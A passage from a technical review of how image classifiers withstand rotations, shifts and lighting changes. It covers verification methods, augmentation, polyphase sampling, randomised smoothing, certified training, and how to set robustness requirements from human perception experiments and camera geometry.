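| Swin | 88 million | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT, large | 230 million | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

They conclude that networks with more parameters are more robust and that depth helps more than width, but the evidence is mixed. Swin has nearly twice as many parameters as ResNet-101 but does far worse, and ResNet-152 is deeper than ResNet-101 but does no better. The networks also differ in design and training. The fourth column is firmer evidence than the fifth, because each failure in it is a real transformed picture that the network got wrong.

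In a separate test, ResNet-50 classified 46% of pictures correctly at every point of an exhaustive grid over the same combination, and GeoRobust counted the same 46% as verified. This agreement suggests that GeoRobust's search finds the worst cases well, but it is not a proof.

*Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2025) presents a newer method that narrows this gap in the guarantee. Its tool, H²V, runs a single curve through the whole box of parameters and searches along that curve instead of in several dimensions. Points close together on the curve are also close in the box, but not as close. In a two-dimensional box, the distance between two points can grow with the square root of their distance along the curve. The limit on how fast the margin changes, called a Hölder constant, has to allow for this.

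H²V also estimates its constant from the points it has tried, so it can in principle find the wrong minimum and classify a fragile case as robust. Zhang and colleagues state conditions under which this cannot happen. Outside those conditions they rely on rules of thumb, and they found no incorrect result on a large set of test problems. They applied H²V to ImageNet networks up to ResNet-152, to vision transformers and to video classifiers, all far larger than the networks in the Super-DeepG tests. Cohen and colleagues leave it out of their comparison because aircraft landing systems need guarantees that hold without exception.

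## How can a classifier be made to withstand transformations?

Training a classifier on rotated and shifted pictures makes it more robust, and training on the most harmful of several random transformations works much better. On ImageNet, this raised worst-case accuracy from 31% to 53% without lowering accuracy on unchanged pictures. Special subsampling can make a network exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts, but only if the shift brings nothing new into the frame. Guaranteeing robustness lowers accuracy only a little for lighting changes but a great deal for rotation.

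### Training on transformed images

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of images. Engstrom and colleagues applied a new random rotation and shift to each image every time it came up in training, using the same range as in their tests. They also tried worst-of-10 training, a form of adversarial training in which the program applies ten random transformations to each image and trains the network on the version with the highest loss.

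| Dataset and training | No change | One random transformation | Worst of 775 on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, random | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| MNIST, worst of 10 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10 | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
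| ImageNet, random | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of 10 | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raises accuracy under a random transformation to the level for unchanged pictures, but worst-case accuracy stays 31 points lower. The gap remains because augmentation reduces the average loss over all transformations. Suppose 8 of the 775 grid settings, or about 1%, make the network misclassify a picture. These settings contribute little to the average, and augmentation that draws one setting per pass through the training data will draw a harmful one about once in 100 passes. Worst-of-10 training draws ten settings per pass, so it draws at least one harmful setting in about one pass in ten (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096). It then usually trains on that setting, since wrong answers tend to have the highest loss.

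On ImageNet, random augmentation lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by ten points and worst-case accuracy under shifts alone from 60% to 46%. Worst-of-10 training avoided both drops, although it draws from the same transformations. It takes about six times as long as ordinary training, because each picture needs ten forward passes to find the highest loss and one backward pass to adjust the network, instead of one of each.

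The gains depend on the padding used in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated pictures with black borders had a worst-case accuracy of 60% when tested with black borders and 41% with mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored borders scored 41% with black borders and 54% with mirrored ones. Choosing between the two at random for each training picture gave 57% and 53%, so varying the padding removes most of this dependence.

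Training can also penalise a network directly for giving different outputs to an image and its transformed copy. The program then minimises

loss(f(x), y) + λ · difference(f(x), f(T_d(x))),

where f(x) is the network's output, y is the correct label, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term is necessary because a network that gives every picture the same output has no penalty at all. The second term needs no label, so it can also use unlabelled pictures. The TRADES networks of Rowe and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, and the one trained on harmful rotations and shifts withstood most of them without losing accuracy on unchanged pictures.

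### Subsampling that follows the image

Augmentation mainly helps with pictures that resemble the training pictures. A network's design can guarantee invariance for every picture, even before training.

Blurring before subsampling, the remedy for aliasing described earlier, gives no such guarantee. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, explain that even an ideal blur would not be enough, because it leaves small differences that the thresholds between layers enlarge. Too much blur also lowers accuracy.

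Their alternative is adaptive polyphase sampling. When a network keeps every second value in a row, it can keep those in odd or even positions. Ordinary networks always keep the same positions, so a one-pixel shift changes which values they keep. Adaptive polyphase sampling instead keeps whichever set has the larger sum of squares.

Take the row

0, 3, 1, 2, 0, 0.

The odd positions hold 0, 1, 0 and the even positions hold 3, 2, 0. The sums of squares are 1 and 13, so the network keeps 3, 2, 0. If the row moves one place to the right and its last value reappears at the front, it becomes

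0, 0, 3, 1, 2, 0.

Now the odd positions hold 0, 3, 2 and the even positions hold 0, 1, 0, so the network keeps 0, 3, 2, the same values as before, moved one place. A ReLU has the same effect on both versions, and averaging over all positions gives 5/3 for each. A network that always kept the odd positions would get an average of 1/3 before and 5/3 now.

In a two-dimensional feature map there are four sets to choose from, and all the maps in a layer use the same choice. If the convolutions also wrap around at the edges and the network ends by averaging over positions, it gives exactly the same scores after any whole-pixel circular shift, in which the strip that leaves one side of the picture reappears on the other. The classifier is then locally transformationally robust to circular shifts for every image, although maps with an odd number of rows or columns can still cause errors at the edges.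 Chaman and Dokmanić report that the method also improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A moving camera brings a new strip of the scene into view, so the shift it produces is not circular. The difference starts at the edge of the picture, and each layer amplifies it and spreads it further inwards. The alias-free network that Shifman and Weiss tested failed on some photographs for this reason. The guarantee does cover an MNIST digit that stays inside its black border, because ordinary and circular shifts of such an image give the same result.

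The guarantee also fails for shifts by a fraction of a pixel, because choosing between odd and even positions cannot undo the blur from interpolation. And if two sets have almost the same sum of squares, a little pixel noise can change which set the network keeps.

*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the sum of squares with a selection rule learned from data. The reason given is that invariance alone is of little use, since a network that always outputs zeros is also invariant. The method also applies to layers that enlarge feature maps, so in networks that label every pixel, the output shifts along with the input.

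Vision transformers cut the picture into patches, so choosing where the patch grid lies is like choosing between the odd and even positions. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the grid can lie in 256 positions. A transformer could compute its patch descriptions for all 256 and keep the grid whose descriptions have the largest sum of squares. Comparing sums over the raw pixels would not work, because under circular shifts every grid covers all the pixels, so the sums would be equal. The transformer would also have to stop using absolute patch positions. The guarantee would again hold only for circular shifts by whole pixels.

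### Building in rotation

A quarter turn of a square picture moves every pixel exactly onto another pixel, so it needs no interpolation. If R is a quarter turn and f gives the network's scores, the average

g(x) = ¼ · [f(x) + f(Rx) + f(R²x) + f(R³x)]

does not change when the picture makes a quarter turn, because the turn only reorders the four terms. This quadruples the running time. Rotation-equivariant networks build the symmetry into each layer by applying every filter in several orientations, so that turning the picture turns the feature maps with it. Subsampling can break this symmetry, because in a map of even size a quarter turn moves some odd positions to even ones.

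No such exact result is available for a 10-degree rotation. Using filters in more orientations can make the responses more similar, but the rotation still changes pixel values through interpolation and moves the corners of the image out of the frame.

Exact invariance to small rotations would also be too strong, because repeated small rotations turn a "6" into a "9". Even invariance to quarter turns makes the two digits indistinguishable, since two quarter turns make a half turn. Built-in rotation invariance therefore suits pictures with no natural upright position, such as microscope images, but not road signs, where a quarter turn changes the meaning of an arrow.

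### Undoing the change before classifying

Another option is to estimate the transformation, reverse it and classify the corrected image. For lighting without clipping, a simple formula does this exactly. Let m be the average of the picture's pixels and s their standard deviation, and replace each pixel p with

(p − m) / s.

If the lighting changes every p to αp + β, with α above zero, the average becomes αm + β and the standard deviation becomes αs. The new result is

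(αp + β − αm − β) / (αs) = (p − m) / s,

the same as before. Any classifier that receives only these corrected values is robust to all such changes in brightness and contrast. Clipping breaks the guarantee because it destroys detail that no formula can restore. Dividing by s also amplifies noise in pictures with little contrast, and the classifier can no longer use the overall brightness to tell a night scene from a day scene.

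Rotation is harder to undo, because the program has to infer the angle from the picture. If the estimate is always within 3 degrees of the true angle, the classifier only has to withstand rotations of up to 3 degrees instead of the original 30. But turning the picture back doesn't restore content that has left the frame, and it requires a second interpolation, which blurs the picture further. A wrong estimate can also spoil a picture that needed no correction, for example by turning an upright "9" into a "6".

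A large pretrained model can help choose how far to rotate a picture before classifying it. The program rotates the picture by several candidate angles, uses the model to score how typical each version looks, and passes the highest-scoring version to the classifier. The classifier needs no retraining, but the large model has to run once per candidate. When two candidates have nearly equal scores, a small change to the picture can also switch the chosen angle, so the method does not guarantee local transformational robustness.

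### Voting over random transformations

Engstrom and colleagues made several randomly transformed copies of the input picture, ran the network on each and took the most frequent label, which avoided estimating the angle. The transformations were rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5% of the picture's size. In the table, "wider range" means that training used rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to about 13%.

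| Dataset and training | No change, single run | No change, vote | Worst case, single run | Worst case, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 80.4% | 2.8% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 90.0% | 92.7% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10, wider range | 91.0% | 93.4% | 71.2% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 73.2% | 31.4% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, random | 66.0% | 72.4% | 32.9% | 44.5% |
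| ImageNet, worst of 10 | 76.1% | 74.9% | 52.8% | 56.5% |

Voting among transformed copies of an image helps when few angles cause errors, because the network then classifies most of the copies correctly. It cannot help a network that gets most of the copies wrong. On MNIST, voting lowered the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%.

Voting also recovers most of the ten points of accuracy that random augmentation lost on unchanged ImageNet pictures. The augmented network trained almost entirely on transformed pictures, so it probably classifies transformed copies more accurately than the original.

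Training on a wider range of rotations helps because voting uses further rotated copies of the picture. If someone turns a picture by 30 degrees, the copies used in the vote can reach 45 degrees. On CIFAR-10, worst-case accuracy with voting was 77.3% after worst-of-10 training on rotations up to 30 degrees, and 81.5% after the same training up to 40 degrees.

The running time grows with the number of copies. The answer can also differ between two runs on the same picture, since each run draws new transformations. A guarantee therefore has to refer to the label that would win with unlimited copies, because that label is fixed.

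### From a vote to a guarantee

*Randomised smoothing* is the version of voting that comes with a guarantee. The simplest case is brightness. Let h be an ordinary classifier and b a random brightness change drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g gives an image x the label that h gives most often to x + b, where b is added to every pixel. Suppose h gives label A with probability p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B.

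Suppose someone brightens the picture by β before it reaches the classifier. Adding the random brightness b then gives h the input x + β + b, which is the original picture with a random brightness change whose mean is β instead of 0. The brightness changes for which h outputs A stay the same, but the distribution of the random change shifts by β.

The probability of A falls most if h answers A only at brightness values below some threshold, because the distribution then moves away from all of them at once. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The threshold is then σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and for positive β the probability of A after the brightening is at least

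Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − β/σ).

By the same reasoning, the probability of any other label is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + β/σ).

Label A therefore stays ahead, for brightening or darkening, as long as

|β| < (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.4, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the label stays the same for every brightness change below 0.51. The derivation does not depend on the internal structure of h, so it applies to a network of any size.

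In practice, a program estimates p_A by sampling. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) ran the network on 100,000 random versions of each picture and computed a lower limit on p_A from the count. An unusually favourable sample makes this limit too high, and the certificate may then be wrong. They capped the probability of too high a limit at 0.1% per picture, so 500 test pictures would produce at most 0.5 wrong certificates on average.

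The derivation requires brightness changes to add up exactly, which clipping prevents. Li and colleagues certify brightness and contrast changes without clipping, so their guarantees do not cover overexposed pictures.

### Why rotation needs a detour

The same derivation for rotation would require that turning a picture twice by 15 degrees gives exactly the picture turned once by 30. It does not, because each turn interpolates, which blurs the picture a little more. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) identified this obstacle, along with rounding, in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* and proposed three defences that handle the interpolation error differently. The first gives only a heuristic guarantee, the second a guarantee over a distribution of inputs, and the third a guarantee for the individual picture.

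The method of Li and colleagues returns to pixel noise. Adding independent normal noise to every pixel does compose exactly, and the formula above then holds with the straight-line (L2) distance between two images in place of |β|. It gives a ball of safe images around any picture. The program certifies a range of angles in three steps:

1. It rotates the picture by many closely spaced angles.
2. It computes an upper limit M on the distance from any rotated picture in the range to the nearest one it has sampled.
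3. It checks by random sampling that the safe ball around every sampled picture has a radius larger than M.

If all the checks succeed, the balls together cover the whole curve of rotated pictures.

To compute M, the program also rotates the picture by finer angles between the sampled ones, and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the picture can change between those finer angles. This takes little computation because it never runs the network. In one CIFAR-10 setting with 556 sampled angles and 200 finer ones per gap, computing the bound took less than two seconds per picture. Without the finer angles, the program would have had to test the smoothed classifier at about 111,000 angles instead of 556 to get the same precision.

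The balls are small compared with the movement of the curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Changing each value by 0.0017, which is less than half a step on the scale from 0 to 255, moves the picture outside the ball. Noise with a larger σ gives larger balls for the same probabilities but makes the picture harder to recognise.

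The next table gives the ImageNet results for 500 pictures. The undefended network classified 74.4% of them correctly. The fourth column gives the smoothed classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack tried, and the fifth gives the undefended network's.

| Change | Correct without change | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Undefended, attacked | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±0.4 | 72.2% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% | 45 |
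| Contrast ±40% with brightness ±0.4 | 72.2% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% | 326 |
| Shift, up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% | 162 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% | 2,358 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% | 1,201 |

Smoothing works very well for brightness. It lowers accuracy on unchanged pictures by two points, and the certified accuracy is only 0.4 points below the accuracy under attack. The undefended network's 18.4% may overstate its weakness to real lighting, because the unclipped changes produce pixel values that no stored photograph contains.

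For rotation and scaling, smoothing provides a guarantee but hardly improves the classifier. Under attack, the smoothed classifier did about as well as the undefended network for rotation and 13 points worse for scaling. The noise explains much of this. With σ = 0.25 instead of 0.5, the rotation classifier was right on 55.6% of unchanged pictures, but its certified accuracy fell to 9.8%. With σ = 1, both figures were lower than with σ = 0.5, at 32.2% and 20.0%. The method also blackens the area outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, which is about a fifth of the picture. This makes the result independent of padding but removes the corners.

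On CIFAR-10, much weaker noise (σ = 0.05) was enough. The smoothed classifier labelled 83.2% of unchanged pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 70.6% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, so the loss on ImageNet is not typical of all image sizes.

Certifying one ImageNet picture for rotation took 39 minutes on average, but certification happens only in testing. For a camera, the time needed to classify each picture in use matters more. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* reports that the smoothed classifier needs up to 10,000 runs for every answer. At the speed of the brightness test, roughly 0.45 milliseconds per run, 10,000 runs would take about 4.5 seconds.

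Later methods expanded the range of transformations covered more than they improved the results for rotation. *GSmooth* (2022) also covers other kinds of blur and pixelation, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for scaling by up to 30% was 54.3%, compared with 58.8% for Li and colleagues' method. *General Lipschitz* (2023) handles gamma correction (a nonlinear brightness adjustment common in cameras) and various combinations of transformations. Its certified accuracy was only 6% for combined changes in contrast, brightness and position, with shifts of up to 15 pixels, though the methods it was compared with gave no certificate for this combination.

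### Training with the verifier's bounds

The deterministic verifiers in the previous section give guarantees that have no chance of being wrong, but they often fail to prove that a network is robust when it is. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* introduces Certified Geometric Training (CGT), which addresses this by training the network to be easy to verify.

For each training image, the program picks a random angle θ and a narrow interval from θ − ν to θ + ν. The verifier FGV computes lower and upper limits for every pixel over that interval and passes them through the network to get limits on each class's score. The program then builds a worst-case set of scores from the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. If the correct class has limits of 1.2 and 3.1 and another class has limits of 0.4 and 1.5, the program compares 1.2 with 1.5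 and records a mistake, even if the correct class has the highest score at every angle in the interval.

Training minimises

κ · loss(scores at θ) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores).

The second term raises the correct score and also pushes the limits on the scores closer together. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5, while the interval slowly widens from zero, so the network first learns to classify and then to be verifiable. For CIFAR-10 rotations, the final interval was only a thousandth of a degree wide, but every pass draws new angles, so training eventually covers the full range.

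The table compares four kinds of training for CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, all verified with FGV.

| Training | Correct without change | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Random rotations | 83.7% | 0.04% |
| Random rotations with harmful pixel noise | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| Random rotations with bounds for pixel noise | 62.2% | 46.4% |
| CGT | 80.5% | 63.2% |

FGV can prove almost nothing about the network trained on random rotations because its interval limits grow too quickly from layer to layer, so the figure of 0.04% does not mean that the network fails on nearly every picture. The third row shows why the shape of the limits matters. The training in that row also used a verifier's limits, but it surrounded each rotated picture with a pixel cube. CGT used limits computed for the rotation itself, and its accuracy on unchanged pictures was only three points lower than with random rotations.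 Each pass through the data took 6.1 seconds instead of 5.1, and the trained network needs only one run per answer.

Widening the training interval raises certified accuracy at first but lowers ordinary accuracy throughout. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 2 degrees and shears of up to 2%, the narrowest interval tried gave 73.5% ordinary and 45.6% certified accuracy, and the widest gave 66.6% and 50.8%.

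CGT is less convincing on TinyImageNet. The larger of its two networks classified 32.2% of unchanged pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 17.4% for rotations of up to 5 degrees. Cohen and colleagues certified about the same share for these rotations on a more accurate network without geometric training. They also beat CGT on scaling by up to 2% (36% against 21.3%) and shearing by up to 2% (48% against 25.7%). A more precise verifier may therefore help more than training a network for a less precise one, although Cohen and colleagues tested only 100 pictures and used a different network.

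CGT also works for networks that output a number instead of a label. One test used a network that predicts a steering angle from pictures taken by a car's front camera. After ordinary training with rotated pictures, its average error was 6.07 degrees. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, the verifier could prove only that the predicted angle would be between 90 degrees left and 90 degrees right. With CGT, the average error fell to 5.36 degrees and the limits were 5.43 degrees apart on average. Training with dropout, which switches off random nodes to prevent overfitting, gave a lower error of 4.85 degrees, but the limits were 178 degrees apart.

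### Matching the method to the change

Lighting changes are the easiest to handle. Subtracting an image's mean pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation has almost no drawbacks, and it makes a classifier exactly invariant to changes in brightness and contrast unless they clip pixel values. Smoothing lowers accuracy on unchanged ImageNet pictures by about two percentage points and requires running the network many times for each prediction, but it works with any network.

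Adaptive polyphase sampling is worth including for shifts because it doesn't reduce accuracy, but the classifier also needs training on shifted crops to handle new content at the image's edge. A smoothed classifier adds little for shifts, since whole-pixel shifts produce so few images that a program can test them all.

For rotation and scaling of photographs, engineers must currently choose between high accuracy and a proven guarantee. Worst-of-10 training classified 76.1% of unchanged ImageNet pictures correctly and 52.8% under the worst rotation and shift found, but it gave no guarantee for angles between the tested ones. Smoothing gave a guarantee for 30.4% of pictures but classified only 46.2% of unchanged ones correctly. The networks and test pictures differ, but those differences can't explain a 30-point gap on unchanged pictures. CGT avoids most of this loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10,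 but nobody has shown this on full-sized photographs of many classes.

Robustness to one set of changes only partly carries over to others. Li and colleagues trained a smoothed classifier on blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, then tested it on all the corruptions in ImageNet-C, including fog, snow and frost, at the highest severity. It classified 21.9% of the pictures correctly, compared with 18.3% for an undefended network and 25.7% for AugMix, a method that trains on mixtures of many altered copies and gives no guarantee.

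## Which changes, and how large, should a classifier be required to withstand?

A classifier should withstand the image changes expected in use, up to the point where the correct label would be different or a person could no longer recognise the object. Engineers can calculate the range of expected changes from the camera's mounting, lens and working distance. The limits of human recognition have to come from experiments, and the main ones so far give limits for noise, blur and lighting but not for rotation, shift or scale.

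### Where the right label changes

Robustness to rotations of up to 1 degree is a different property from robustness to rotations of up to 30 degrees, and requiring too wide a range can force a classifier to make mistakes. A half turn makes a "6" into a "9", so a classifier that keeps its answer must be wrong in one of the two positions. For *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 68 pictures that show something different after a half turn, and made images of 342 short character strings. A half turn reverses the order of the characters and can change each one, so "168" becomes "891". Five of the nine vision-language models they tested (models that take both pictures and text) read more than 95% of the strings correctly in both positions.

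Conflicts start well before the half turn. Suppose a classifier must correctly label a "6", and a "9" that is the same shape upside down, at every angle up to R in either direction. Turning the "6" by 90 degrees one way and the "9" by 90 degrees the other way produces the same image, which would need both labels, so R must stay below 90 degrees. In general, if a turn of D degrees changes one class into another, R must stay below D/2. For arrows pointing ahead and left, which are 90 degrees apart, the limit is 45 degrees. An equilateral triangle standing on its base looks like one standing on its point after a turn of 60 degrees, so the limit is 30 degrees for a classifier that must tell the two apart. Engstrom and colleagues tested rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

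Lighting changes can also make an image impossible to label, for example by turning every pixel black. If pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and β is zero, any contrast factor α below about 0.002 does this, because even white rounds to 0. People can no longer see the object at much milder settings, but no formula gives the threshold.

### Images that people cannot tell apart

Under Kouvaros and Lomuscio's general criterion, a system is robust if it gives the same label to any two images "that human perception finds indistinguishable". Their example of a vehicle's camera doesn't fit this wording, because people can easily see a change of angle, distance or light. People can see that a digit has been rotated by 10 degrees, for example, and still read it.

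Taken literally, the criterion covers only tiny transformations. It is also too strict because it applies to every pair of images. Like global robustness, it would therefore force a "6" and a "9" to share a label. The formal definition avoids this problem but leaves the choice of range open.

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues separate changes that people cannot see from visible changes that leave the object recognisable. An invisible change should never affect the output. Engineers have to justify the requirement for each type of visible change separately. A complete requirement specifies a transformation, a range for its parameters, and what each output should do over that range.

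Systems that do more than classify should be judged on each output. If an object moves left, an object detector should keep the label but move the box around it. Networks that estimate depth from a single photo can fail in a way that a test of labels would miss. According to *Which Way Is Up?* (2026), they estimate an object's distance mostly from its vertical position in the picture, and adjust only partly when the camera rolls.

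Even the line between visible and invisible changes is hard to draw by formula. Hu and colleagues used a measure of how visible a distortion is to conclude that random noise with a variance of up to 0.067 was invisible in a street scene. Noise with a variance of 0.001 made the object detector YOLOv4 mistake a sign for a traffic light. They do not state the scale of the pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a variance of 0.067 means that pixels typically change by about 0.26, a quarter of the way from black to white, which is plainly visible. On a scale from 0 to 255, rounding to whole numbers would have erased noise with a variance of 0.001, so it could not have fooled the detector. The scale was therefore probably 0 to 1, which would make the limit for invisible noise much too high.

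### Measuring what people can still recognise

For visible changes, the same group used experiments. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions should not affect the machine's either.

They chose the changes using *CV-HAZOP*, a checklist of hazards for computer vision, such as poor light or an unfocused camera. Two software libraries offered 50 image transformations, 45 of which matched a hazard on the list. Of these, 31 could vary continuously, and the team tested eight. All eight alter pixel values without moving the picture.

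The same change can affect two pictures differently. For example, brightening makes a dark picture clearer but washes out a bright one. The team therefore used a formula called visual information fidelity to measure how much visual information each change destroys. The loss runs from 0 to 1, and changes that are invisible or improve the picture count as 0.

About 2,000 people recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and decided whether it showed a car. For each transformation, the team prepared 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. The team then sorted the altered pictures by information loss and looked for two thresholds, the loss at which accuracy fell significantly below its level on the originals and the loss at which people's answers stopped matching those for the originals. These are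 the thresholds for ImageNet pictures.

| Change | Loss at which accuracy falls | Loss at which answers change |
|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |

A network meets the requirement if its accuracy and its answers stay stable under changes at least as large as those people can withstand. Testing whether the answers stay the same doesn't require correct labels, so engineers can also do it on unlabelled pictures from the field.

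People tolerated large losses, partly because the task was easy. Telling a car from other things takes less detail than reading the number on a speed sign, so these thresholds may be too high for other tasks. The thresholds also depend on the images. For the small CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell at a loss of 0.60 under JPEG compression, compared with 0.94 here.

The statistical test also raises the threshold when a study has fewer participants, because a drop in human accuracy then has to be larger to count as significant. A small study could therefore result in a stricter requirement for classifiers than people can meet.

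None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. This is weak evidence that the ImageNet networks lack robustness, because their accuracy fell by at most about half a percentage point. Noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 99.53% to 99.08%. To pass, its accuracy on noisy pictures had to exceed its accuracy on the originals by 1.645 standard deviations, which would have required an accuracy of about 100.5%. The threshold was this high because Hu and colleagues used the standard deviation between batches of 50 pictures, which was 0.61 points. The average over all 200 batches is much more certain than a single batch, and using its uncertainty would have made the test possible to pass.

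The CIFAR-10 networks provide better evidence of a shortfall. One network's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% under contrast changes within the limit for people.

### Comparing whole curves

A single threshold doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls beyond it. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared people and networks over the full range, from no loss of information to total loss. The study included 14 kinds of change, 16 object categories, 21 networks and 7,718 participants, again with 200 milliseconds per picture.

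Their main score is

1 − (average human lead) / (average human accuracy),

where the lead counts as zero wherever the network does better. If people average 80% and lead by 20 points on average, the network scores 0.75. A score of 1 means that the network never falls behind.

No network matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was widest for blur. Under Gaussian noise, three networks were at least as consistent as people at every level, and more accurate than people once the loss exceeded 0.85, where little of the picture is visible. Some of the gap is easy to close. Retraining an ordinary ResNet-50 on altered versions of about 12,000 pictures raised its score for median blur from 0.64 to 0.83.

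Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not cover geometric changes. Visual information fidelity compares the original and altered pictures place by place, so it would treat a harmless shift as a serious loss. Rotation doesn't need such a formula because ten degrees is the same turn in every picture. Researchers could sort the pictures by angle and look for the angle at which human accuracy drops. Later work, presented at the software engineering conference ESEC/FSE in 2023, extends Shen and colleagues' approach from classification to detecting and outlining objects.

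### People and models facing turned objects

The closest thing to a human limit for geometric change comes from Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They turned three-dimensional computer models of 51 objects in random directions and had 24 people, five image classifiers and several vision-language models choose between two labels for each picture.

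| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Anyone who bases a requirement on human performance must therefore specify how long people may look. Without a time limit, participants took two seconds on average, and turning the objects made no difference to their accuracy. A rotation limit based on the 200 milliseconds in the car experiments might be much lower than a driver with time for a second look would need.

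The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because the researchers chose nearly half of the turned pictures for having fooled another network. On the rest, the five classifiers averaged 80% and people still scored close to 100%. Most of the drop in accuracy came from large turns, since the classifiers scored between 91% and 100% when the objects turned by only 10 degrees.

These results do not directly give a range for camera roll. Turning an object in depth hides some surfaces and reveals others, so rotating the original picture cannot produce the new view.

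Newer models are good at recognising rotations of photographs but less good with unfamiliar shapes. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. For photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92.7%. For handwritten characters from 50 scripts, turned by 10 to 90 degrees, they were right 75.6% and 76.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

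Matching a scene across camera viewpoints is harder still. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna matched every scene seen from the same viewpoint but only 31% of those seen from a viewpoint at least 45 degrees away, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Both tests measure how well a model judges geometry, not how well it recognizes objects. A model can fail them and still classify a dog correctly from every angle, so they do not measure local transformational robustness.

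### From a loose bracket to a number of pixels

Engineers can also derive the range from the conditions in which the system will work. Suppose a camera takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide and sees 60 degrees from left to right. Its focal length in pixels is

f = 960 / tan 30° ≈ 1,663.

An object at an angle φ from the centre of view appears f · tan φ pixels from the centre of the picture. If a loose bracket lets the camera yaw (turn sideways) by 0.5 degrees, an object in the centre moves

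1,663 × tan 0.5° ≈ 14.5 pixels.

At the edge, the picture moves by 1,663 × (tan 30.5° − tan 30°), or about 19.4 pixels. A yaw is therefore close to a shift, but it also stretches the picture slightly towards one side.

The classifier usually receives a resized picture, which changes the size of the shift in pixels. Shrinking the whole picture to a width of 224 pixels reduces the 14.5-pixel shift to 1.7 pixels. If the program instead cuts out a fixed window 60 pixels wide and enlarges it to 224, the shift grows to 54 pixels, almost a quarter of the input's width. Anyone setting a requirement in pixels therefore has to specify whether it applies to the original picture or to the classifier's input. If a detector finds the object first, the window moves with the object, and the classifier has to withstand only the detector's error in placing the window.

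Roll turns the picture about its centre. One degree of roll moves a road sign near the edge, about 960 pixels from the centre, by 2 × 960 × sin 0.5°, or about 17 pixels. It also turns the sign by one degree, which moves the left and right edges of a sign 60 pixels wide by only half a pixel relative to its middle. A window that follows the sign removes most of the shift but leaves the rotation.

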